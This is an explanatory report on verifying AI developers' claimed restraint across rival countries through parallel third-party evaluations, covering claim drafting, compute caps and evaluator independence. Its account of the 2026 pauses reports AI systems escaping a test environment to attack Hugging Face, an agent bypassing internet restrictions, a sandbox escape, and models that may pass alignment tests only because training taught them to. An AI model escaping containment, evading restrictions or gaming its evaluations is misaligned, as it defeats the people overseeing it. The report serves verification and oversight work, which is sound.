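# Verifying an AI developer's claimed restraint through parallel third-party evaluations across national borders

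## What parallel evaluation of claimed restraint means

Parallel evaluation is a proposed way for people in a rival country to check an AI developer's claim that it has paused training, held back a finished model or kept its work below some limit. Evaluators whom each side trusts examine the developers separately, apply the same criteria and exchange their results. As far as public reporting shows, the United States and China have no such arrangement, although their governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

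### The problem of one-sided restraint

Arden and Boreal are imaginary developers in Country A and Country B, whose governments compete. Arden says it will not train a larger model for six months. If both developers pause, they gain six months to study the systems they already have. If only Arden pauses, it loses customers and perhaps a lead that its government regards as a matter of national security, and the world is hardly safer, because Boreal builds the more powerful model instead. Officials in Country B also have reason to doubt Arden's announcement, since a false one could help Arden by persuading Boreal to slow down.

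People in both countries described this problem in September 2026, during an American debate about slowing AI development. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes several of their remarks. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his own slowdown proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries did not join. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecommunications analyst, said of the American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

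Suppose, using invented numbers, that Arden values a joint pause at 4, carrying on while Boreal pauses at 3, a race at 2, and pausing alone at 0. If Arden believes that Boreal will pause with probability *p*, then pausing is worth 4*p* and carrying on is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Pausing is the better choice only when *p* is above two thirds. Both developers may therefore prefer the joint pause and still race, because neither is sure enough that the other will pause. Good evidence of Boreal's restraint raises *p*, and may raise it enough to make pausing the better choice for Arden.

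Suppose instead that carrying on alone is worth 5 to Arden, not 3. Arden then does better by carrying on whatever Boreal does, and proof that Boreal has paused makes cheating more attractive. Evidence helps in this case only if Boreal acts on it. If an evaluation exposes a breach by Arden with probability *d*, and Boreal responds by resuming its own training, cheating is worth 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d* on average, which is no better than the joint pause once *d* reaches one third. Ma's remark fits this harder case, in which every company would rather keep training while the others pause, and Amodei's dilemma fits either case. A plan for checking restraint therefore also needs to cover what happens after a bad result.

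### What a restraint claim covers

From here on, a "restraint claim" is a developer's statement that it has not done, or has limited, some AI development or release over a stated period. An example is "Arden started no new training run between 1 January and 30 June." "Arden takes safety seriously" doesn't qualify, because no record could contradict it. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced pauses in parts of their work during 2026, in varying detail.

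Restraint means different things at different stages of a developer's work. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output fits the data or feedback that the developer supplies. Developers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, from which they can resume training months later. Deployment means making a model available to customers or to the company's own staff. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, for instance whether it can find and exploit a software flaw without help.

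Restraint at one stage is not evidence of restraint at another. Arden could stop training and sell its existing model more widely. It could also withhold a new model from the public while its engineers use that model to write code for its successor. A capability evaluation of the model Arden hands over cannot reveal a stronger checkpoint that Arden keeps to itself, so evaluators need evidence about the developer's records and computers as well as its models.

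*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, gives three examples of claims that such evidence might support: that a given set of computers is only running finished models and not training new ones, that the model running on those computers is the specific one that passed certain tests, and that training is following the code and data the parties agreed on. Amodo wants outsiders to be able to check narrow claims like these while the developer keeps its weights, its customers' data and unrelated infrastructure details private. Amodo builds verification equipment, so it has an obvious interest in the idea, and it describes its own system as a pilot.

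### Mirrored and paired arrangements

A third-party evaluator is an organization, separate from the developer, that examines the developer's models, records or practices. Here, Evaluator A is the one Country A trusts, and Evaluator B is the one Country B trusts. There are two ways to divide the work between them.

In a mirrored arrangement, Evaluator A examines Arden and Evaluator B examines Boreal, each in its own country, and they exchange reports. No foreigner enters Arden's offices or handles its weights, which probably makes this the easier arrangement for governments to accept. But officials in Country B then have to trust Evaluator A instead of Arden, and Evaluator A works under Country A's laws and may receive money from its government. The two reports also describe different models. If Evaluator A finds that Arden's model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and Evaluator B reports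 25% for Boreal's, the gap may come from the models or from how hard each evaluator tried to draw out their abilities.

In a paired arrangement, both evaluators examine the same developer, so officials in Country B get a report on Arden from people they trust. If the two reports disagree, the evaluators can go back and look for the cause, because both reports cover the same company and the same records. For this to work, Arden has to admit an evaluator that a rival government trusts, and Country A has to be satisfied that Evaluator B will not take home Arden's weights or methods. Country A would presumably ask for a paired evaluation of Boreal too, since evaluating Arden alone gives it no information about Boreal.

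The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which Amodo points to, is a loose precedent for the paired form. American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The comparison makes AI look somewhat easier to verify than it is, because seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion from far away, while a training run inside a data centre produces far less evidence that a distant observer could detect.

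Both arrangements leave each evaluator free to reach its own conclusion. Common inspectors would be a single body, agreed on by both sides, that examines developers in both countries. Using one method would make its reports much easier to compare, but the two governments would first have to agree on its staff and powers.

### The calls for a slower pace

The idea that companies should control the speed of AI development, and that governments should be able to check it, entered public politics in the second half of 2026. On 28 July, employees of the major AI developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Amodo, the signatories asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems are used to build better ones. The letter was therefore partly a request for verification research.

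Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed on 12 September. The news agency ANI summarised its three steps as outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI promised to match it.

Only the third step is international, and Amodei's requests there are in tension. The Insider, a Russian-language outlet relaying a report in The Washington Post, reported that he called China an authoritarian country that might misuse AI, but also urged the US government to seek an agreement with it on international limits. According to Qi, he also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against alleged distillation (training one model on the output of another) by Chinese laboratories. A reader in Beijing could take these requests as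 an invitation to a joint slowdown or as a plan to keep China behind.

Chinese officials and state media took it the second way. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, responded to the slowdown proposal on 14 September by saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI. In the remarks that Qi reported, he did not discuss how anyone might check a slowdown. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had published an article that weekend in a journal under China's internet regulator. According to The Insider, he wrote that some countries invoke national security to restrict others' access to advanced technology. Global Times ran a column describing Amodei's initiative as part of a cold-war playbook. Its articles are good evidence of the official mood, but we can learn little from its choice of experts about the range of opinion among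 Chinese researchers.

American officials also disliked the proposal. President Trump rejected a slowdown on the same Monday that Guo did. The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

Something close to self-regulation followed. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). The Associated Press reported that the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its signatories are all American, so even full compliance would not require a company to show a foreign evaluator anything.

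### The dialogue between the two governments

The US and Chinese governments held talks while this debate continued. They decided at a summit in Beijing in May to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The first session followed in September, and China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held it under their existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the two teams at the consultations in New York, according to the ministry's briefing (CCTV News, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*).

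During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to hold the dialogue regularly. The official Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), listed a dialogue to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits, with its next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's version, that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. On 28 September, Guo said China was willing to keep talking to the United States in this framework and insisted on the central role of the United Nations in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

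Bessent made the clearest official reference to testing in prepared remarks on 10 November. He said that the United States expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could give evaluators in the two countries some of the shared criteria that parallel evaluation needs. It would not give either side a result about a particular developer, and Bessent did not suggest that it would.

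It is unclear whether the November session took place. On 8 October the Chinese foreign ministry was asked for a date and referred the question to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a later Taiwanese report, said that both sides had confirmed the 27th, evidently of November. On 24 November, a caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still gave only the month. The article proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Public reporting up to early December does not show that either government confirmed that the session had happened or published an agenda or an outcome, so there is no public evidence that officials discussed testing in it.

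Xi and Trump did meet in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". He had previously resisted regulation, so this was a change, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of the guardrails' content, their timing or how they would apply in the two countries.

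Bessent later told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement concerns military command rather than a developer's pause, but it raises the same problem, since each government has the other's word and no announced way to check it.

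The dialogue also depends on a trade relationship in which computing power is in dispute. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. On 1 December, China's commerce ministry called such rules an attempt to suppress the country's AI development, as Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* reported. Anyone who proposes inspecting Chinese data centres to verify a pause will have to answer that suspicion. The presidents' next chance to say what their guardrails are is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where they were expected to hold their fourth meeting of the year, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

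## Turning a promise of restraint into claims that can be checked

Before an evaluator can examine Arden, both sides have to agree on what Arden has promised, and the terms used in the 2026 debate are little help. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, called the term "pacing" vague and noted that it could cover many policies. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay. That may be a good rule for a company deciding when to resume work, but it gives a rival government very little to check, because Arden itself would decide how much time was enough.

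### Five kinds of claim

The simplest promise is a pause in training, in which Arden trains nothing new for six months. The best support for this claim is a complete list of the jobs run on every computer Arden owned or rented, which an evaluator can compare with the number of chips, the electricity bills and the dates of saved checkpoints. One genuine checkpoint dated within the six months would disprove the claim. During the pause, Arden can still sell its existing models, design the next one, and have the current one write practice problems for it. If that preparation saves four months of later work, the six-month pause delays Arden by only two months.

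A cap on training computation limits the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For the first stage of training a language model, engineers usually estimate this number by multiplying the model's parameters by the tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's size, its data and the hours its chips were busy should all be consistent with the declared figure. If the chips were busy for much longer than the declared run required, that would be evidence of a breach.

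The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. Generating those attempts can take a lot of computation, so the parties have to decide whether that computation counts toward the cap. They also need a rule for linked runs, or Arden could train up to the cap, save a checkpoint and start a "new" run from it. A training cap does not limit the computation a finished model uses when customers or staff use it.

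Arden could instead accept a ceiling on capability, promising not to build a model that can do a specific dangerous thing. One of OpenAI's thresholds could serve as such a ceiling, although the company uses it to decide which safeguards a model needs, not as a limit. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. If every model Arden holds repeatedly failed well-resourced tests of these abilities, that would support a claim to be below the ceiling. One success that a second evaluator can reproduce would refute it. Arden could still train as much as it liked below the ceiling and run any number of copies of a model just under it.

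A delayed or restricted release is the easiest form of restraint for outsiders to observe. On 7 August OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities, and a White House official confirmed that the company had told the administration of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Customers could see that Astra was not on sale, but outsiders could not tell that it was late because the original timing had been unclear. Contracts and access records would support a claim of delay, and a customer with working access would refute it. For a restricted release, such as OpenAI's plan to open Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first, an evaluator would need to try the public version and see the list of testers. Neither a delay nor a restricted release limits the developer's own use of the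 model.

OpenAI later held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, so the delay depends on its own judgement and not on a date.

Limits on AI-automated research are the least developed kind. IFP proposes that policymakers specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Past a threshold, developers would have incentives to move staff and computing power to safer work. IFP leaves open which activities to choose, such as those above a certain speed or those aimed at particular capabilities. The evidence would probably come from logs of the experiments that AI agents launched, the computing power they used and the human approvals they received. Experiments launched beyond the limit would refute a developer's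 claim to have stayed within it. But the same log could be read in different ways. If an Arden engineer approved 500 agent-designed experiments with one click, Arden could count them as human-led while Boreal counted them as automated. Research by people would remain unrestricted, and IFP accepts that AI might still improve much faster under such a limit than it does today.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing severe risks, includes a threshold for automated research. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic commits at that threshold to pursuing the relevant goals in a public roadmap, but makes clear that these goals are not hard commitments. An evaluator could report that Anthropic had missed a goal, but the miss would not be a breach.

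### How better algorithms loosen a computation cap

A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP stays the same while researchers learn to get more out of each operation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. If the halving time is *h* months, a cap in force for *t* months permits a model that would have needed 2^(*t*/*h*) times the cap when it took effect. After one year that factor is about 2.8 on the central estimate, 1.8 if halving takes 14 months and 5.3 if it takes 5. After two years it is 8, with a range from about 3 to 28.

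Even that range probably understates the uncertainty. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to whether they can break into a computer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the gain over the same period came from improvements that help large models more than small ones, so a developer under a low cap might gain less than the average. Both studies stop at 2023, before developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning. More recent evidence conflicts. IFP notes that Anthropic's benchmarking shows its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

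Negotiators could lower the cap on a schedule to cancel the gain, but they would have to agree on *h*. If they assumed 14 months and the true value was 5 months, after one year the lowered cap would allow about 2.9 times what they had intended. A short-term cap would be simpler. Over three months, the gain would be a factor of between 1.2 and 1.5 for any *h* in the interval, which the parties could ignore, and they could set a new figure at each renewal.

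### Why absence is harder to prove

OpenAI's assessment of Astra shows how much easier it is to prove that a model can do something than that it can't. On 18 August the company had preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and by 1 September it had concluded that it was. Part of its evidence was a complete attack on a hardened browser, in which Astra escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath. A second evaluator could settle whether Astra has this capability by reproducing such an attack.

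No single test can prove that a model is unable to do something. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, an evaluator who makes 100 attempts has a 37% chance of seeing only failures. It takes about 300 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%, and even then the result holds only for the prompts and tools the evaluator used.

To verify a pause, the evaluator also has to know that it has checked everywhere a forbidden run could take place. Suppose Arden hands over accurate logs from nine of its ten computing clusters. The forbidden run may be on the tenth. If an evaluation covers 80% of the places where a run could be, and would recognise one there nine times in ten, its detection probability (the chance of revealing a breach that did occur) is 72%. Officials in Country B who had put the chance of a breach at 30% should lower it to about 11% after a clean report. That estimate is still too low,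 because a developer that wanted to cheat would choose the 20% that nobody examines. The chips there limit how large a run could be.

The parties can reduce this difficulty by stating what Arden's chips did instead of what Arden didn't do. An evaluator would have to search everywhere to confirm that "Arden did no training". If the claim is instead that "every chip in these three data centres spent the period on the jobs in this list", the evaluator can compare a finite set of chips and jobs, and then has one separate question to answer, which is whether Arden has other chips.

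### A template for a checkable claim

A claim that two evaluators could test separately and reach the same answer on needs at least these terms.

| Term | What the parties write down |
|---|---|
| Who is bound | The company that makes the claim, by its legal name |
| Activity | The work it will not do, defined so that an engineer could sort a list of jobs into covered and not covered |
| Quantity and threshold | How much is too much, in FLOP, test scores, users or experiments, with a total as well as a limit per run |
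| Baseline | What existed at the start: running jobs, saved checkpoints, planned release dates |
| Start and end dates | The hour and time zone, or a condition that ends the claim |
| Affiliates and rented computing | Subsidiaries, partners, contractors and cloud providers |
| Exceptions | Permitted work, such as safety tests, with its own limit |
| Who may declare it ended | A named person or body, and how soon the other side must hear |

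The baseline is easy to forget, but without one Arden can announce that it has delayed a model it never planned to release that month, or halve a training budget it had doubled the week before. A condition can replace the end date in the template, so Toner's idea of pacing fits, provided that the parties name the safety standard and the person who decides whether Arden has met it.

### The pauses of 2026 as the companies worded them

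OpenAI announced a pause on 18 August, after its models had broken out of a test environment in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published by OpenAI, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its "latest models intended for deployment". OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI did not give start or end dates for the two weeks, or explain how it distinguished models intended for deployment from research models. A developer could reclassify a model simply by changing its plans for it.

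On 1 September OpenAI described the same pause as covering "certain frontier training", including some of Astra's. The August wording seems to cover all reinforcement learning on one class of models, while the September wording seems to cover only selected training. Both may be accurate. OpenAI also said that it had "restarted" the large run on 28 August, although earlier that month it had called the run "planned". An evaluator would want to know whether the run had begun before 28 August. If it had, there should be a gap between two of its checkpoints, and if it had not, there should be no checkpoints from before that date.

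The next pause was wider. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). (Inference means running a model rather than training it.) The pause would last until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system's security further. The phrase "with tool-use" may apply only to inference, or also to training and evaluation, in which case training without tools could have continued. Two evaluators could also easily disagree about which models count as the "most capable models".

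Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI disclosed this only on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. For three weeks, anyone relying on the September announcement would have thought the pause was still in force. OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Eleven days before 1 October is 20 September, the day of the incident, but OpenAI decided on the wider pause only "subsequently", so some of the work covered by the wider pause may have continued for part of the 11 days.

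This pause also seems to have had an unwritten exception. Before resuming, OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using the company's strongest models for such tests. An agent that attacks a network is using tools, so OpenAI probably had to do some of the paused work to end the pause. That was sensible, but an evaluator who saw those models at work would have had no agreed text for distinguishing a permitted test from a breach of the pause.

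In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic reported that it had paused "higher-risk" environments on unreleased models for "several weeks" while it built an automatic detector for escape attempts. Environments are the simulated settings, with tasks and scoring rules, in which a model practises during reinforcement learning. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the date of the report, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better detector. Anthropic gave no dates for the pause and did not name or count the environments, so an outsider could not have known how large the pause was.

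Anthropic also described an earlier "freeze", which a reader could easily mistake for a pause in training. For about a month from April, it stopped all changes to the environments it used in production so that staff could repair them, and it flagged more than 10% of them for faults. It did not claim to have stopped training. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was fully pausing. It noted that Anthropic had just released a new model, Fable 5.1, which had probably finished training well before, and that OpenAI was about to release Astra.

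Outsiders could have checked very little beyond those releases. Press reports on OpenAI's pauses rely on the company for how long the pauses lasted and what they covered. Two outside groups, the evaluator METR and the safety organization Redwood Research, had reviewed some of OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. The Straits Times reported that they had not verified the company's later fixes to its production safeguards, though those fixes were separate from the pause.

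Anthropic asked that coordination across the field be "legible and verifiable", but did not ask the same of decisions inside one company. These pauses were decisions inside individual companies, made in response to security failures rather than to reassure a rival government. It would therefore be unfair to fault the companies for not meeting that standard.

### The September pause, rewritten

With the template, OpenAI's September announcement might have read as follows.

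> From 00:00 UTC on 21 September 2026, OpenAI will do no covered work. Covered work is training, evaluation or internal use of a listed model in which the model can run code, call other software or send data over a network. OpenAI will give both evaluators a list of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol on an agreed test, with each model's latest checkpoint and any job running at the start. The pause applies to subsidiaries, partners and contractors, and to rented and owned computers. OpenAI may run security tests of its training environment if it logs each one and uses no more than 1% of the computing power it used for reinforcement learning in the previous week. The pause ends when OpenAI's chief scientist certifies that the company has closed the network gap and passed the attached security tests, but not before 1 October. OpenAI will tell both evaluators within 24 hours.

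The 1% allowance, the 24 hours and the choice of the chief scientist are invented. The dates follow OpenAI's count. The capability line comes from OpenAI's practice in August, when it already required extra monitoring for models "of Sol capability or higher" (GPT-5.6 Sol preceded Astra).

This version could turn out to be false. If OpenAI did not decide on the wider pause until 23 September, its job logs would show covered work on the 21st and 22nd, and either evaluator could report a breach. Nobody could have checked the original announcement on that point, because it gave no starting hour. The rewritten version has a drawback for OpenAI, which must give a list of unreleased models to someone a rival government trusts. Precise wording also lets a developer see exactly what a pause covers, and so which work to move outside it.

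### Cotra's objection

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks much of the talk about verification is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argued that companies' claims about risk and safety are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove, and she has the same concern about checking "pacing commitments." Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and when a model scores well on a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), it is hard to know whether training merely taught it to pass. She also argued that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would rather see outside investigators produce and publish new evidence than confirm claims this imprecise.

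Three days later, OpenAI conceded part of this in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The paper treated full safety cases, the comprehensive risk arguments used in the aviation and nuclear industries, as an aspiration.

Cotra is right about claims such as "this model is safe to train further", but checking a claim that no listed job ran between two dates requires only complete logs, not a theory of how AI systems might escape control. The published pauses were imprecise too, mostly because they lacked dates, lists and definitions, which better drafting can supply. Better drafting can also make a computation cap or a delayed release precise. Capability ceilings and limits on automated research are closer to the claims she criticises, since they depend on measurements that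 experts dispute. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, has even argued on the podcast ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier.

Cotra's objection also applies to the end of a pause, even a well-drafted one. OpenAI kept its largest run on hold in August while it gathered more evidence of alignment. With the right logs, an evaluator could have confirmed that the run restarted on 28 August. But whether OpenAI had enough evidence by then is the kind of question that Cotra says nobody can yet answer well. Two evaluators could agree on every date and still disagree about whether the developer was entitled to resume. A fixed minimum period avoids that dispute until it ends, so a rival government has a reason to prefer one.

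The records needed to check the simpler claims may soon exist. 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that OpenAI's guidelines call for tamper-proof records of what its agents do in reinforcement learning, evaluation and internal use, and for auditors to have enough access to check the safety documents. OpenAI wrote the guidelines for its own oversight and was still putting them into practice when the article was published. But if the records covered every cluster, an evaluator could use them to check the dates of a claimed pause.

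## Choosing evaluators that each side can accept

In October 2026 Anthropic began letting a team from METR, an American nonprofit that had already reviewed some of OpenAI's systems, work inside the company with access close to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Suppose METR also confirmed that Anthropic had paused a training run. An official in Beijing might accept that METR was independent of Anthropic and still doubt the result, because an American organization could be reluctant to tell China that an American company had not kept its commitment.

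### Independence and acceptability

An evaluator is independent if Arden cannot influence its conclusions, and acceptable if Country A would let it do the work and Country B would believe its report. An evaluator can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. Country B's intelligence service has no reason to flatter Arden, but Country A would never let it in. A respected laboratory in a neutral country might be acceptable to both governments but get most of its income from Arden.

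Doubts about an evaluator weaken its evidence even if the evaluator is honest. In the earlier example, an evaluation with a 72% chance of revealing a breach lowered Country B's estimate that Arden had cheated from 30% to about 11%. Suppose officials in Country B think there is a 50% chance that Evaluator A would keep quiet about a breach it had found. They would then see only a 36% chance of learning about a breach, and a clean report would lower their estimate from 30% to only about 22%.

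Making an evaluator more independent of the developer can make it less acceptable to a rival state. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that publicly accountable government bodies should play a bigger part in designing tests when companies and private evaluators lack the right incentives. They have domestic regulation in mind, where a government agency is a good counterweight to a company. But the agency's loyalty to its own government is a rival state's main reason to distrust it.

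### What to ask of an evaluator

Evaluators first need expertise that fits the claim they are checking. Anthropic wants its evaluators to understand how tests of a model can mislead, for instance when a model behaves well only because it is being trained. That knowledge matters for checking a ceiling on capability, whereas checking a pause requires people who can read job logs, storage records and electricity bills. Both kinds of specialist are scarce. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for advanced AI developers, wrote in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that few outside organizations could do rigorous and secure assessments, and that the lack of technical standards made their results hard to compare. If each side also rejects evaluators from the other side's country, there are even fewer to choose from.

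An evaluator must also have no financial reason to please the developer. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists several such reasons besides a direct fee: reliance on one company's repeat business, shares in the company, and the hope of a job there later. Shares are a difficult case because many specialists come from AI companies and cannot sell their holdings for some time. The paper cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a warning. Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and it overlooked signs of fraud. A rival government would ask about donors and state grants as well as money from the developer.

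The evaluator's appointment should not depend on the developer's approval. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups in November 2026, and in many cases it can approve each member of their teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A company may reasonably want this power to protect its secrets, but a developer could also use it to reject people until it gets a lenient team. It could end contracts early for the same purpose. It would be safer to appoint the evaluator for the whole period the claim covers, plus the time needed to write the report, and to let only the appointing side dismiss it.

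Ties to a government are harder to judge. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that some tests of biological or nuclear risks require classified data, so the people who design them need security clearances. A clearance brings legal duties to the government that grants it, which would worry a rival government. But checking a pause or a cap on computation requires no classified information about weapons, so the evaluators for those claims could be people who have never held a clearance. They could also declare any past work for an intelligence service.

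Both evaluators must also protect Arden's secrets from thieves, and Evaluator B must keep them from its own government as well. Keeping the work on the developer's machines partly solves this, though it protects files better than it protects what people remember. Six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

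Finally, the evaluator must be free under its own country's laws to send its conclusion to the other side. If Country A can classify a report that Arden cheated, Country B should treat silence from the evaluator as a bad sign.

### Who should pay

Existing evaluators are funded in different ways. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024 (CNBC, 2026). It also said that it took no payment from OpenAI for its review of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic pays directly for specialists from the consulting firm Accenture because it considers the work urgent, but it thinks pooled or government money should fund such work in the long term.

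Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor paid directly by the company it audits would ask after an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?" Gifts remove that pressure from Arden, but the donors may have strong views about AI or come from the same country as the developer. A government can pay enough to keep an evaluator going without Arden's money, but the evaluator then depends on the state.

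A pooled fund has a precedent in German steam boiler inspection. After a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which Koivula and Tlaie describe as the beginning of TÜV, the German network of safety inspectors. An AI version could collect a fixed sum from every developer before the evaluations began, so that no company could reduce its payment after a bad report. In a paired arrangement, it might be simpler for each government to pay the evaluator it trusts, provided that Arden pays neither.

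American lawmakers are considering licences as another protection. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposes that governments license "Independent Verification Organizations" to test whether AI companies meet set criteria. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 includes this idea, and California's governor signed two related bills in September. A licence could give an evaluator some standing against a large company. The home government could also withdraw it, so a rival would need to know on what grounds.

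### Four ways to choose

The table suggests one workable set of terms for evaluating Arden. The same terms would apply in reverse to Boreal.

| Evaluator | Selection and veto | Payment | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Country A | Country A proposes a list, and Country B strikes out names | Country A or a pooled fund | Country A chooses another name left on the list |
| Nominated by Country B | Country B proposes individuals, and Country A may refuse them on security grounds | Country B | Country B names a substitute by a fixed deadline |
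| From a third country | Both governments must agree | Equal shares, paid in advance | A reserve agreed at the start takes over |
| Mixed team | Each government picks half, and each may refuse individuals | Each pays its own members, and they split shared costs | The government that picked a member picks the successor |

An evaluator from Country A, as in a mirrored arrangement, is the easiest to admit, but it might describe a breach as a technical misunderstanding or obey an official who tells it that publishing would harm national security. Country B would then receive a clean report and could not tell whether it was honest. Letting Country B strike names from the list of candidates would remove those it trusts least, but officials could put the same pressure on anyone left.

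A nominee of Country B has the opposite incentives. It gains nothing by hiding Arden's breach, but it could steal Arden's methods or announce a breach that never happened. Country A could also refuse every nominee and claim to be cooperating. A limit on refusals would prevent this, though Country A is unlikely to accept one that might force it to let in a spy. The two governments could instead allow any number of refusals but agree that after the third, Arden's claim counts as unchecked.

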